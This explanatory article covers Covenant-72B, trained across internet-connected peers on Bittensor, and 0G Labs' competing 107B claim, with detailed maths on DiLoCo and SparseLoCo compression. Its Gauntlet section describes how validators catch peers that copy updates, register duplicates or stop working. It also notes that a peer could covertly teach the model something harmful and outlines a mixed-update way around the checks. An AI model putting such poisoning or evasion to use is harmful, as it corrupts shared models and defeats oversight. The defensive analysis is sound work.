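# Covenant-72B: Training a 72-Billion-Parameter Model over the Internet, and 0G Labs' Claim to a Larger One

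## What Bittensor and 0G Labs announced

Covenant-72B is a large language model trained between September 2025 and early 2026 on separately owned computers connected over the ordinary internet. It has 72.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies normally train models of this size in a single data center, where fast links join thousands of chips. Covenant AI, the organization behind the run, let anyone with suitable hardware take part. It used Bittensor, a blockchain network with a cryptocurrency called TAO, to coordinate and pay participants. After the model drew wide attention in March 2026, the blockchain company 0G Labs responded that it had trained a larger decentralized model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025.

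Both networks have tokens whose prices can move with such news, and much of the coverage came from outlets that write for token holders. The technical papers are more reliable about what happened, and they do not always match the announcements.

### The training run and its release

Bittensor is a marketplace where people earn cryptocurrency for AI-related computing work. It was little known outside the cryptocurrency world, but its venture backers included Polychain, Digital Currency Group and dao5, according to *VCs are pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into Bittensor* (Schwartz, 2024).

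Covenant AI started on this network under the name Templar. *Checkpoint-One*, its progress report on the run, describes three platforms: Templar for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from raw text), Basilica for renting out computing power, and Grail for later training by trial and reward. Covenant AI's earlier models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter run started on 12 September 2025, with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 over what The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* describes as a dispute about who controls the network.

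By February 2026, TAO Daily, the Bittensor community's news site, had reported the end of pre-training. *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* put the total at roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, while the later technical report gives about 1.1 trillion. The difference may arise because Covenant AI estimates the total from the number of participants and their expected pace. It relies on an estimate because participants submit only their model updates and process text at different speeds.

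Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) wrote the technical report, *Covenant-72B*. The team is from Covenant AI, with two co-authors at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The listing for *Covenant-72B* (2026) on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, is dated 9 March. The team described the training run as the largest of its kind in both computing power and model size, and counted at least 70 distinct participants over its course. Anyone can download the model. Covenant AI's model card, *Covenant-72B*, lists its license as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification.

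Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, gave a measured early assessment from outside the cryptocurrency press. In *ImportAI 449*, he called the run a meaningful win for distributed training and compared the model's performance with that of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. He noted that perhaps 160 chips worked on Covenant-72B at a time, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a leading model. He considered the model "a long way from the frontier", but thought the technique was worth tracking and could imagine such models running on people's own devices.

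### The exchange on the All-In podcast

Most people who heard of the run heard of it from the technology and investment podcast All-In, which published an interview with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, on 19 March. About half an hour in, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, one of the hosts, turned to open models and mentioned a training run on "this crypto project called Bittensor". According to the transcript of All-In's *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026), Palihapitiya said that the project had trained a "4 billion parameter llama model", with a group of people contributing "excess compute", and called this "a pretty crazy technical accomplishment". Huang replied, "Our modern version of folding at home."

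The size was wrong by a factor of 18. Templar and the Opentensor Foundation, which supports Bittensor's development, soon corrected it, as recorded in TAO Daily's *Bittensor Ecosystem Recap* (2026). Palihapitiya also said the run took place "two days ago", but it had lasted for months and ended by February, and the technical report was more than a week old when the episode appeared. "Llama model" is accurate for the design, which follows Meta's Llama 3, but Covenant AI trained its model from scratch rather than starting from Meta's.

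"Excess compute" is the most misleading phrase, because it suggests spare capacity on ordinary computers. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are data-center processors. Huang's comparison to Folding@home has the same weakness. Folding@home volunteers donate idle time on their own computers to simulate how proteins fold, while Covenant AI's participants ran specialized machines and earned tokens for it. Palihapitiya's "random people" is more accurate, since participants didn't need anyone's approval. The remark that each person "gets a little share" fits the training text, which the system divided among participants, but not the model, because each participant worked on a complete copy.

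When Palihapitiya went on to ask about open source and decentralized computing, Huang answered that the world needs both proprietary and open models ("not A or B, it's A and B"). He did not address who supplies the chips, and he neither named Bittensor nor judged its method. The Defiant's *Bittensor subnet tokens surge as TAO rally boosts ecosystem* nevertheless reported that Huang and Palihapitiya had "endorsed" Bittensor's training model. 0G Labs wrote that Huang had said decentralized AI training works, but the transcript of the exchange contains no such statement.

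The market still reacted, and TAO Daily reported a 17% jump in TAO's price. TAO rose about 90% over March, according to Whale Alert's *Bittensor subnet tokens hit ~$1.47B as TAO rallies ~90%* (2026), and Templar's own token gained 444% in 30 days. The podcast cannot explain the whole rise, because The Defiant described a rally that was already under way and sped up on 20 March. The mistake about size hardly mattered within the community. In *Chaos, correction, and Jensen*, a Bittensor newsletter, Zacharia laughed at it but still treated the broadcast as the moment everyone in the network had been dreaming of.

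### 0G Labs' reply

0G Labs, short for Zero Gravity Labs, builds a blockchain for AI applications. It announced the launch of that blockchain and its token in September 2025 (0G Labs, 2025), so by the following March it was competing with Bittensor for much the same investors. It replied to Bittensor's announcement on about 25 March. CryptoDiffer's *0G Labs Begins Public Retrain of 107B Parameter AI Model* (2026) reported the central claim, that 0G had "the largest decentralized AI model on record". MEXC's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026), a news report that the cryptocurrency exchange reposted, added that the model was 48 percent larger than Bittensor's, that it had been trained in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile, and that 0G had begun to retrain it in public and would release the result.

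This is based on *DiLoCoX*, a June 2025 paper in which Qi, Zhu and colleagues presented a framework, meaning a set of methods and software, for training very large models over slow connections. Six of the nine authors, including the first, worked at China Mobile (Suzhou) Software Technology, a software arm of the Chinese mobile operator. The other three were at 0G, including its chief executive, Michael Heinrich. Qi, Zhu and colleagues reported that the framework could pre-train a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second network, and believed it was the first decentralized framework to handle more than 100 billion parameters. They used "decentralized" to mean clusters of machines with slow links between them, regardless of whether the clusters had separate owners or strangers could join.

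0G Labs (2025) announced the paper in a press release on 22 July 2025. The release credited the result to "0G's researchers" in collaboration with China Mobile, and quoted Heinrich calling DiLoCoX "both a proof of concept and a statement of intent". 0G Labs' blog post about the same work, *Beyond Centralized Limits*, goes further. Its title describes the model as the first "globally distributed" one of that size, and the post says that Heinrich, 0G's technology chief Ming Wu and other experts conceived the framework.

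July 2025 is therefore the date of the publicity. The experiment must have taken place earlier, because a June paper describes it, and 0G Labs' own account from March 2026, *DiLoCoX*, bases the claim on that paper. 0G Labs is franker there than the news reports are. It concedes that the 107-billion-parameter run was a proof of concept over a simulated connection and that there is no model to download yet. It also describes Covenant-72B as a model and DiLoCoX as a framework for training models, which undercuts the headline comparison.

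### How Bittensor assigns and pays for work

A blockchain is a ledger. Many computers keep identical copies of it and add to it under shared rules, so no single computer can rewrite it. Cryptocurrencies use a blockchain to record who owns what. Bittensor also uses one to record who did a piece of computing work and how others rated it.

The network consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of task. The owner of a subnet defines the task and how to score it. Participants called miners do the work, and computers called validators evaluate the miners and post scores to the blockchain. There, an algorithm called Yuma Consensus turns the validators' scores into payments, according to Bittensor's *Understanding Subnets*. Each validator stakes tokens, which means locking them up as a deposit, and Bittensor weights its scores by the size of that stake. A validator earns more when its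 scores agree with those of the others, according to Bittensor's *Questions and Answers*.

Subnet 3, which Templar ran, trained Covenant-72B. Each miner on the subnet was a peer in the training run, with at least eight B200 chips, who downloaded text, trained on it and submitted the resulting changes to the model. The training happened off the blockchain. Peers uploaded their changes to online storage and posted only the location and a key for reading them to the blockchain, which left a public, time-stamped record of who had contributed.

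Bittensor pays participants in two currencies. TAO is shared by the whole network, and each subnet has its own token, called alpha, which people can exchange for TAO in the subnet's pool. According to Bittensor's *Network Participants*, a subnet's daily alpha is split 18% to the owner, 41% to validators and 41% to miners. A peer's income therefore depended on both its scores and the price of Templar's token. That price rises as people put more TAO into the pool, and the pool gains value whenever TAO does. This helps explain how Templar's token could rise several times as fast as TAO in March.

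### Why machines that train together must exchange updates

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. It assigns a probability to each possible token, and the training software calculates a loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. From the loss, the software calculates a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter were slightly higher. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is one training step, and a full run repeats it many thousands of times.

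Training on one machine would take too long. With the settings that Lidin and colleagues report, a peer processed about 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, so a single peer would have needed around three and a half years of uninterrupted computing to process 1.1 trillion. The usual solution is to give every machine a copy of the model and a different part of the text. Different text produces different gradients, so if each machine applied only its own, the copies would drift apart into many models, each trained on a small part of the data. To prevent this, the machines average their gradients before every step, an operation called all-reduce, and all apply the same average. The copies stay identical, and each step has the same effect as if one machine had processed all the text for that step.

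A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and that is the obstacle to training over the internet. Suppose that each entry takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, and that a peer can upload 110 megabits per second, the limit that Lidin and colleagues assumed when they measured their system:

- 72.7 billion entries × 2 bytes ≈ 145 gigabytes, or about 1,164 gigabits
- 1,164 gigabits ÷ 0.11 gigabits per second ≈ 10,600 seconds, or about 2.9 hours

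Each step of Covenant-72B took a peer about 40 seconds to compute. If the peers had sent a gradient over the internet after every step, as in conventional training, their chips would have sat idle more than 99% of the time, and the uploads for the run's roughly 186,000 steps would have taken about 62 years. Sending the same gradient takes about three seconds over the 400-gigabit links that 0G Labs cites for data centers.

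Covenant AI and the DiLoCoX team both started from DiLoCo, a 2023 method that makes the exchanges less frequent. Each peer takes many training steps, called inner steps, on its own copy of the model before it communicates. A block of inner steps followed by one exchange is a round, and Covenant-72B used 30 inner steps per round. At the end of a round, each peer subtracts its changed copy from the shared model that the round began with. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient because the peers average these differences and apply the average to the shared model much as they would a gradient. For example, if a parameter started the round at 0.50 and two peers moved it to 0.47 and 0.49, their pseudo-gradients for it are 0.03 and 0.01. The average is 0.02, and in the simplest case the shared value becomes 0.48.

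Exchanging less often does not make each exchange smaller, because a pseudo-gradient also has an entry for every parameter. With 30 inner steps, a Covenant-72B peer would have computed for 20 minutes and then uploaded for 2.9 hours. Qi and colleagues found the same problem under more generous assumptions. They considered a 100-billion-parameter model on three clusters with one-gigabit links, using 32-bit entries and 500 one-second steps between exchanges. After about eight minutes of training, each exchange came to 533 gigabytes and took 1.18 hours. They concluded that the data had to shrink more than tenfold before training at that scale became practical.

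## Cutting the data that distant computers must exchange

Covenant-72B's peers exchanged updates only once every 30 inner steps, as DiLoCo allows, and sent only one in 64 entries of the pseudo-gradient, at two bits each. SparseLoCo, which combines these methods, reduced a peer's message from 291 gigabytes to about 2. In small-scale tests, the compression reduced quality somewhat compared with ordinary training, and Covenant-72B used heavier compression than worked best in those tests.

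### DiLoCo's two optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. DiLoCo uses one optimizer within each peer and another for the shared model. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the method (*DiLoCo*, 2023) from federated averaging, which trains one model on many people's devices without collecting their data.

The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It uses these averages to take steps of similar size for parameters with small and large gradients. The averages stay on the peer's own machines.

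The outer optimizer takes over at the end of a round, once the peers have averaged their pseudo-gradients. It could simply subtract the average from the shared model, but Douillard and colleagues got poor results that way. They used Nesterov momentum instead, which also takes earlier rounds into account:

- m ← βm + Δ
- θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here θ is the shared model, Δ is the average pseudo-gradient, and m, the momentum, is a running total of past averages. β sets how much of the old total carries over each round, and α, the outer learning rate, scales the whole update. Douillard and colleagues settled on β = 0.9 and α = 0.7.

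The parameter in the earlier example started at 0.50 and had an average pseudo-gradient of 0.02. If m starts at zero, the first update moves the parameter by 0.7 × (0.02 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 0.027. If the next round also produces an average of 0.02, the parameter moves by about 0.038. The updates grow when successive rounds push the parameter in the same direction, while pushes in opposite directions largely cancel.

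Douillard and colleagues tested this on a 150-million-parameter model with eight workers (their word for peers), which exchanged updates every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training on the same amount of data. The comparison slightly favors DiLoCo, because the runs started from a model already trained for 24,000 ordinary steps. One machine that took eight times as many ordinary steps reached 14.72, but needed eight times as long.

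Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, repeated the experiment from scratch and got nearly the same perplexity from DiLoCo (13.73) as from conventional training (13.68). The gap was wider for their 1.1-billion-parameter model. With four workers, it reached a perplexity of 10.76 when they exchanged messages every 125 steps and 11.14 when they did so every 500, against 10.52 for conventional training. They also saw no loss in performance when they used 16-bit entries instead of 32-bit ones, which halves the size of each message.

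Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied how DiLoCo behaves with larger models and more peers. They worked at Google and used 30 inner steps per round, the same number as Covenant AI. With eight copies of the model in training, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% above that of conventional training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% above it at 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo's loss was slightly below that of conventional training. DiLoCo therefore compares better with conventional training as models grow, but worse as peers are added. Covenant-72B had up to 20 contributing peers per round, well beyond the eight that Charles and colleagues tried.

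DiLoCo also copes well with unreliable connections, which is useful in a network whose participants can drop out at any moment. When Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded each worker's update half the time, perplexity rose by only 2.1%.

### What a peer does in a SparseLoCo round

Before it adopted DiLoCo's long rounds, Templar trained a one-billion-parameter model with DeMo, a method that sends a small part of the gradient after every step. According to Templar's *CCLoco*, a blog post about the forerunner of SparseLoCo, communication often took as long as computing even with such small messages. The obvious remedy was to keep the messages small but send them rarely. DiLoCoX, the framework behind 0G Labs' claim, also adds compression to DiLoCo, but by a different method.

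Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues worked out how to combine the two in *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo* (2025, revised July 2026). The team came from Templar and universities in Montreal, so the people who built the method also ran nearly all its tests.

In the equations below, r labels a peer, R is the number of peers that contribute, and eᵣ is a buffer in which the peer stores whatever it has not yet sent. At the end of its inner steps, each peer does the following:

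1. Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. It computes its pseudo-gradient as in DiLoCo, where θᵣ is its own copy of the model.
2. aᵣ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ. It adds what it held back in earlier rounds, after shrinking that amount slightly. Covenant AI set β to 0.95.
3. sᵣ = Q(Top-k(aᵣ)). It divides the result into chunks of 4,096 entries and keeps the k largest in each chunk, ignoring their signs. Covenant AI set k to 64. The function Q then rounds each of these entries to two bits, which can distinguish four values. The peer uploads sᵣ.
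4. eᵣ ← aᵣ − sᵣ. It stores everything that it did not send, including the rounding errors, for the next round. This is error feedback.
5. Δ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) ÷ R. It downloads the other peers' messages and averages them all, counting an entry that a peer left out as zero.
6. θ ← θ − αΔ. It updates the shared model. All peers make the same calculation from the same messages, so they all arrive at the same model. Covenant AI kept α at 1 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.65 late on, when progress had begun to stall.

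Error feedback is needed because keeping only the largest entries introduces a bias. According to *SCAPE* (2026), a paper on sparse communication in training, the kept entries do not match the original gradient even on average, and the error can accumulate if a peer discards the rest. A parameter that needs many small updates in the same direction might then never change.

The table shows two rounds for a chunk of four entries, where the peer may send one entry per round. The numbers are in millionths, and the example leaves out the rounding to two bits.

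| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: carried over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudo-gradient | 10 | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| Sent | 10 | | | |
| Held back | 0 | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| Round 2: carried over (× 0.95) | 0 | −3.8 | 5.7 | 0.95 |
| Pseudo-gradient | 8 | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | −6.8 | 10.7 | 1.95 |
| Sent | | | 10.7 | |
| Held back | 8 | −6.8 | 0 | 1.95 |

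In round 2, entry 1 again has the largest pseudo-gradient, and a peer without error feedback would send it a second time. With error feedback, the amount carried over from round 1 makes entry 3 larger than entry 1, so the peer sends entry 3 instead. It sends 10.7 of the 11 that entry 3 accumulated over the two rounds. The shrinking in step 2 removed the other 0.3.

That loss grows the longer an amount stays in the buffer. At β = 0.95, half of it is gone after about 14 rounds. A Covenant-72B peer sent one entry in 64 each round, so if all entries took equal turns, each would wait 64 rounds and keep only about 4% of its starting value. In practice, large entries are sent more often and some small ones hardly ever are. Lidin and colleagues say the buffer allows this degree of compression "without information loss", which is too strong, because the buffer delays most of the information and some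 of it fades.

The chunks are mainly practical. A weight matrix, the form in which a model stores most of its parameters, splits easily into blocks of 64 × 64, and each chip in a peer's machine can compress its own blocks independently. Templar first reported that chunking also improved the trained model significantly. In the later tests by Sarfi and colleagues, it made little difference to SparseLoCo, which had a loss of 2.72 with chunks and 2.73 without.

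### From 291 gigabytes to 2

For every entry that it sends, a peer has to give both the value and the position in the chunk. The value takes 2 bits. The position takes 12, because a chunk has 4,096 positions and 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12. This gives the compression that Lidin and colleagues report as "more than 146×":

- Full chunk at 32 bits per entry: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
- Compressed chunk: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
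- 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Covenant-72B has 72,747,327,488 parameters, which are divided into about 17.8 million chunks. At 896 bits per chunk, the compressed pseudo-gradient takes up 1.99 gigabytes, while the full one would take up 291 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter.

The 146-fold figure comes from a comparison with 32-bit entries. Jaghouar and colleagues found that 16 bits work just as well, so 73-fold is a fairer measure of what SparseLoCo adds. Because peers exchange data only once every 30 steps, each uploads about 2,200 times less than it would by sending a 16-bit gradient after every step. At 110 megabits per second, one compressed upload takes about 2.4 minutes, compared with 2.9 hours for uncompressed 16-bit entries. That is still longer than the 70 seconds that Lidin and colleagues report for the whole exchange.

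Each peer downloads more than it uploads. In an ordinary all-reduce, machines add up their gradients as the data passes between them, which works because every machine sends the same entries in the same order. SparseLoCo's peers each choose different entries, so a standard all-reduce on their shortened messages would add together numbers that belong to different parameters, as *SCAPE* points out. Covenant AI therefore had every peer download all the other peers' messages in full. With 20 contributors, each peer downloads about 38 gigabytes per round from the other 19. Each additional contributor adds 2 gigabytes to everyone's download but doesn't change the size of the upload.

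Positions take up 12 of every 14 bits in the message, which is more than necessary. A peer that lists 64 positions one by one also transmits their order, which has no use. There are about 2 to the power of 471 ways to choose 64 positions out of 4,096, so 471 bits are enough to identify any choice. Using 7.36 bits per position instead of 12 would reduce the message by a third, to 1.3 gigabytes.

Lidin and colleagues considered this but decided against it because encoding schemes that came close to the limit added "significant overhead". But Sarfi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, report that they wrote an encoder that came within 0.6 bits of the limit with "negligible runtime overhead". They give figures for 32, 128 and 256 entries per chunk, but not for the 64 that Covenant AI used. If the encoder works as well in a live run, Covenant AI sent about 40% more data than it had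 to.

### Why error feedback can replace momentum

DiLoCo depends on its outer momentum. SparseLoCo has none, but step 2 above makes up for this. DiLoCo computes its momentum as βm + Δ, and SparseLoCo updates its buffer the same way, as βe + Δ, but then subtracts what it has sent. When a peer sends only a few entries per round, the rest of the buffer keeps growing just as momentum would. By the time an entry is sent, it contains several rounds of accumulated change.

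Sarfi and colleagues tested this idea in stages on a 512-million-parameter model, with eight peers and 15 inner steps per round:

| Method | Final loss |
|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 2.760 |
| DiLoCo without outer momentum | 2.868 |
| DiLoCo with a separate momentum on each peer | 2.759 |
| The same, with the largest 25% of momentum entries removed after each round | 2.761 |

Removing the outer momentum clearly hurts. The version with separate momentum, which reached 2.759, is mathematically the same algorithm as DiLoCo, as Sarfi and colleagues prove in their revised paper. They had originally presented the 2.759 as a key finding. Each peer's momentum is a weighted sum of its pseudo-gradients, and averaging these sums across peers gives the same result as averaging the pseudo-gradients first and then summing them with the same weights. The separate-momentum and DiLoCo runs therefore had to agree,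 apart from small numerical differences.

The 2.761 result is more informative. In that test, each peer deleted the largest quarter of its momentum after every round, much as a SparseLoCo peer deletes what it has just sent, and the model was no worse. The test did not fully reproduce SparseLoCo, because the peers still sent full-size updates.

Error feedback and outer momentum work badly together. When Sarfi and colleagues added DiLoCo's outer optimizer to SparseLoCo, the loss rose from 2.70 to 3.39. Templar had the same problem in its first attempts and suspected that momentum reinforces the errors the error-feedback buffer is supposed to correct. A sent entry already contains several rounds of change, and momentum would keep applying it in later rounds. Sarfi and colleagues also tried compressing after the momentum step instead of before it. On a 178-million-parameter model, the loss was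 3.15, compared with 2.97 for DiLoCo and 2.91 for SparseLoCo.

### What the compression costs in quality

The main comparison also used the 512-million-parameter model. Sarfi and colleagues trained it on 10.3 billion tokens of web text, about 20 per parameter. The eight peers together processed 4.2 million tokens per inner step, so at 15 inner steps per round, training takes about 160 rounds. Conventional training with AdamW reached a loss of 2.69. The table gives the other results with eight peers. Density is the share of entries that a peer sends.

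| Method and density | 15 inner steps | 50 inner steps | 100 inner steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 100% | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% | 2.79 | 2.97 | 3.09 |
| SparseLoCo, 1.56% | 2.74 | 2.89 | 3.02 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
| SparseLoCo, 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| SparseLoCo, 12.5% | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| SparseLoCo, 25% | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.82 |

With 15 inner steps and a density of 3.12%, SparseLoCo nearly matches conventional training and beats DiLoCo while sending a small fraction of the data. At 0.78% it falls behind DiLoCo. Sending more does not always help, because if a peer sends most of its entries, little is left in the buffer to act as momentum, and the method becomes DiLoCo without momentum. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that sparse messages can also work better because the peers' updates interfere with each other less when each peer sends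 only its strongest changes, but they have not tested this directly.

Covenant-72B's density was 1.56%. At 15 inner steps, this density gives a loss of 2.74, slightly better than DiLoCo and 0.05 worse than conventional training. A difference of 0.05 means that the model assigns about 5% less probability to the correct next token, on a geometric average. At 50 inner steps, the loss is 2.89, clearly worse than DiLoCo's. The pattern is the same with 16 peers, which is closer to Covenant-72B's number: SparseLoCo's loss is 2.76 against DiLoCo's 2.77 at 15 inner steps, and 2.92 against 2.87 at 50. Covenant AI used 30 inner steps, between these two settings. The claim that SparseLoCo outperforms DiLoCo is true at the best density for each setting, but these tests do not show that it holds for the settings of the 72-billion-parameter run.

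The DiLoCo baseline may also have been a little weak. Its loss at 15 inner steps is 2.6% higher than with conventional training. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 1.7% for a model of similar size with eight copies, even though their copies exchanged data half as often. The batch sizes and training text differed, so the comparison is rough. But a DiLoCo run with a 1.7% gap would have had a loss of about 2.74 here, the same as SparseLoCo at Covenant-72B's density, though SparseLoCo would still have sent far less data.

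It is uncertain how far these results carry over to a model 140 times larger. The largest model in the controlled comparisons had two billion parameters. With 16 peers, 50 inner steps and a density of 6.25%, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36 on it, against 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for conventional training. Its gap to conventional training was 0.02, down from 0.13 with the same settings on the 512-million-parameter model. Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo improved relative to conventional training as models grew, which is encouraging for Covenant-72B. But the two-billion-parameter model trained on about four times as much text as the smaller one, which may account for part of the improvement.

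Sarfi and colleagues also tested SparseLoCo on a small mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 645 million parameters, with 273 million active at a time. At a density of 3.12%, SparseLoCo nearly matched conventional training and clearly beat DiLoCo, even though the team reused its settings from the earlier models. Many leading models now use this design, but a test this small is weak evidence of how well SparseLoCo would train one of them.

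### Choosing how to save bandwidth

A team that wants to reduce traffic further can take more inner steps, send fewer entries or use fewer bits.

More inner steps mean fewer exchanges, but they give the peers' copies of the model more time to drift apart. In the table, going from 15 to 100 steps raises DiLoCo's loss from 2.76 to 2.87. Douillard and colleagues found a milder effect over a wider range, with perplexity 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps than at 50. SparseLoCo is more sensitive at low densities, because a peer accumulates more changes over a long round but can still send only the same number of entries. At a density of 1.56%, its loss rises from 2.74 to 3.02.

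In these tests, sending fewer entries reduced quality less than waiting longer between exchanges. Three combinations in the table involve similar traffic, between 0.05% and 0.06% of the entries per inner step. Sending 0.78% every 15 steps gave a loss of 2.79, 3.12% every 50 steps gave 2.83, and 6.25% every 100 steps gave 2.94. Covenant-72B's 1.56% every 30 steps amounts to the same traffic as 0.78% every 15 steps, which might have given a slightly better model for the same bandwidth. But Sarfi and colleagues tuned their settings at 15 steps and reused them for the longer rounds, which favors the short ones. Each exchange also involves fixed delays, such as waiting for the slowest peer, that do not shrink with the message.

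Which entries a peer sends matters a great deal. When Sarfi and colleagues had the peers choose 1.56% of the entries at random, the loss was 3.05 instead of 2.74. Peers choosing at random can agree on the positions in advance and leave them out of the message, so a random 6.25% would take up less space than SparseLoCo's 1.56%. But the loss with that larger share was still 2.93.

Using two bits per value gave the same loss as using 32 (2.70), but using one bit raised the loss to 4.79. Going from two bits to one would also have shrunk the message by only 7%, because the positions of the values take up most of it.

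SparseLoCo saves time even on a small model. Sarfi and colleagues limited the connection between peers to about 300 megabits per second and trained the 512-million-parameter model with both methods. SparseLoCo reached DiLoCo's final loss about two hours before DiLoCo did, and compression added only 0.03% to the computation. The time saved should increase with model size, because larger models have larger full pseudo-gradients.

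Adding peers also raises the loss, even when bandwidth is plentiful. Going from 8 to 32 peers raised SparseLoCo's loss from 2.74 to 2.79, with 15 inner steps and a density of 1.56%, and DiLoCo's from 2.76 to 2.82. *SPICE* (2026) offers separate evidence that sparse messages ease this problem. Its peers exchange selected entries with a few neighbors rather than with everyone. For a 134-million-parameter model, going from 8 to 128 copies raised the loss by 1.3%, compared with 5.6% for a similar method that sends every entry.

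## Accepting contributions from strangers and rejecting bad ones

SparseLoCo averages whatever updates its peers send, which is risky in a permissionless run. Peers earn money for their updates and honest training is expensive, so a peer may try to get paid without doing the work. A peer may also want to damage the model. Covenant AI relied on Gauntlet to deal with both problems. Gauntlet tests updates and scores the peers, and the scores determine whose updates count and how much each peer earns. It is good at finding peers that contribute little, but a peer that trains properly and also teaches the model something harmful could probably avoid detection.

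*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) described Gauntlet and its first live test. Gauntlet evaluates an update by its effect on the model, and a peer may produce the update by any method. An alternative was to require every peer to carry out an exact computation, then repeat part of it as a check. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues decided against this because they wanted peers to compete by improving on the standard procedure, for example by processing more text than it calls for.

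### Deadlines and fast checks

Each round ends with a short window in which peers must upload their pseudo-gradients. The cloud storage time-stamps the files, and the blockchain provides a common clock. Validators ignore files uploaded outside this window.

A validator then runs cheap checks on a large group of peers. It looks for missing or late uploads and for files in the wrong format. Peers also send two values from each block of parameters in their copy of the model, and the validator compares them with its own copy:

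- SyncScore = (1 ÷ αN) × Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(peer)|

N is the number of values sent and α is the learning rate. In the first version of the system, every update moved each parameter up or down by exactly α, so the score is roughly the number of updates separating the two copies. It can be too low, because a parameter that moved up and then down ends where it started. A peer fails if its score exceeds 3.

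These checks catch miners who stop working. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the subnet, describes some who did good work until their scores were high, then switched off their machines and kept earning from those scores. Each failed check multiplies part of the peer's score by 0.75, so three failures leave 42% of that part and eight leave 10%. The validator always includes the current top peers in these checks, so it can quickly replace any that stop working.

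### Testing whether an update helps

A peer can pass the fast checks without having trained at all. To find out whether an update is any good, the validator takes a small random sample of peers and applies each one's update separately to the shared model. It measures the loss on some random text D before and after:

- LossScoreᵣ(D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − ηΔᵣ, D)

As before, r labels the peer, θ is the shared model and Δᵣ is the peer's pseudo-gradient. L is the loss, and η is the size of the test step. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the peer's LossScore is 0.002. A harmful update gets a negative score, as does an update that improves the model on the peer's own text but makes it worse at everything else.

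The test step is smaller than the training step because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that larger steps often produced negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

Even with small steps, a peer's LossScore can vary widely between consecutive rounds. The validator cannot test every peer each round, and this variation prevents it from comparing one peer's score from this round with another's from the last. Rankings within a round were more dependable, and peers that processed more text tended to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore uses only the ranking and passes it to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. As with chess ratings, a peer gains more by beating a highly rated opponent than a low-rated one. The resulting rating, called LossRating, carries over from round to round.

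### Catching copies and duplicate registrations

The LossRating alone would reward copying. Updates are public, so a peer could download a good one and upload it as its own before the window closes. One operator could also register several peers and upload the same update from each.

Gauntlet counters both by assigning each peer its own text in every round. The validator calculates the LossScore on the assigned text as well as on random text, and tracks which of the two is higher:

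- μᵣ ← γμᵣ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScoreᵣ(D assigned) − LossScoreᵣ(D random))

The sign is +1 or −1, and γ controls how slowly μ changes. Training on a text lowers the loss on that text in particular, so an honest peer's update should usually do better on its assigned text. If it does so 80% of the time, the peer's μ settles around 0.6. A copied update was trained on another peer's text, so it does better on the copier's assigned text only about half the time, and the copier's μ stays near zero. The same happens to an operator's second peer if it uploads the first one's update.

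This test has a weakness because it records which score is higher but not by how much. A peer could copy a strong update, mix it with one from brief training on its own text, and perhaps pass with much less computation than honest training requires. Lidin and colleagues do not report testing Gauntlet against such a peer.

The penalty for failing a fast check also applies to μ. As published, the rule raises the score of a peer whose μ is negative. For example, multiplying −0.4 by 0.75 gives −0.3.

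### Who contributes and who gets paid

The final score combines the two measures:

- PeerScoreᵣ = μᵣ × LossRatingᵣ

A copier may have a high LossRating, but a μ near zero brings its final score close to zero as well.

The G highest-scoring peers each get a weight of 1/G in the average that updates the model, and all other peers get zero. The validator with the largest stake publishes the list of selected peers. Peers have a reason to follow this list, because averaging a different set of updates would put their copy of the model out of sync with the others.

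Payment depends on how far a peer is above the lowest score, m:

- Shareᵣ = (PeerScoreᵣ − m)² ÷ Σₖ (PeerScoreₖ − m)²

Suppose that three peers score 4, 3 and 1:

| | Peer A | Peer B | Peer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeerScore | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Margin above the lowest | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Margin squared | 9 | 4 | 0 |
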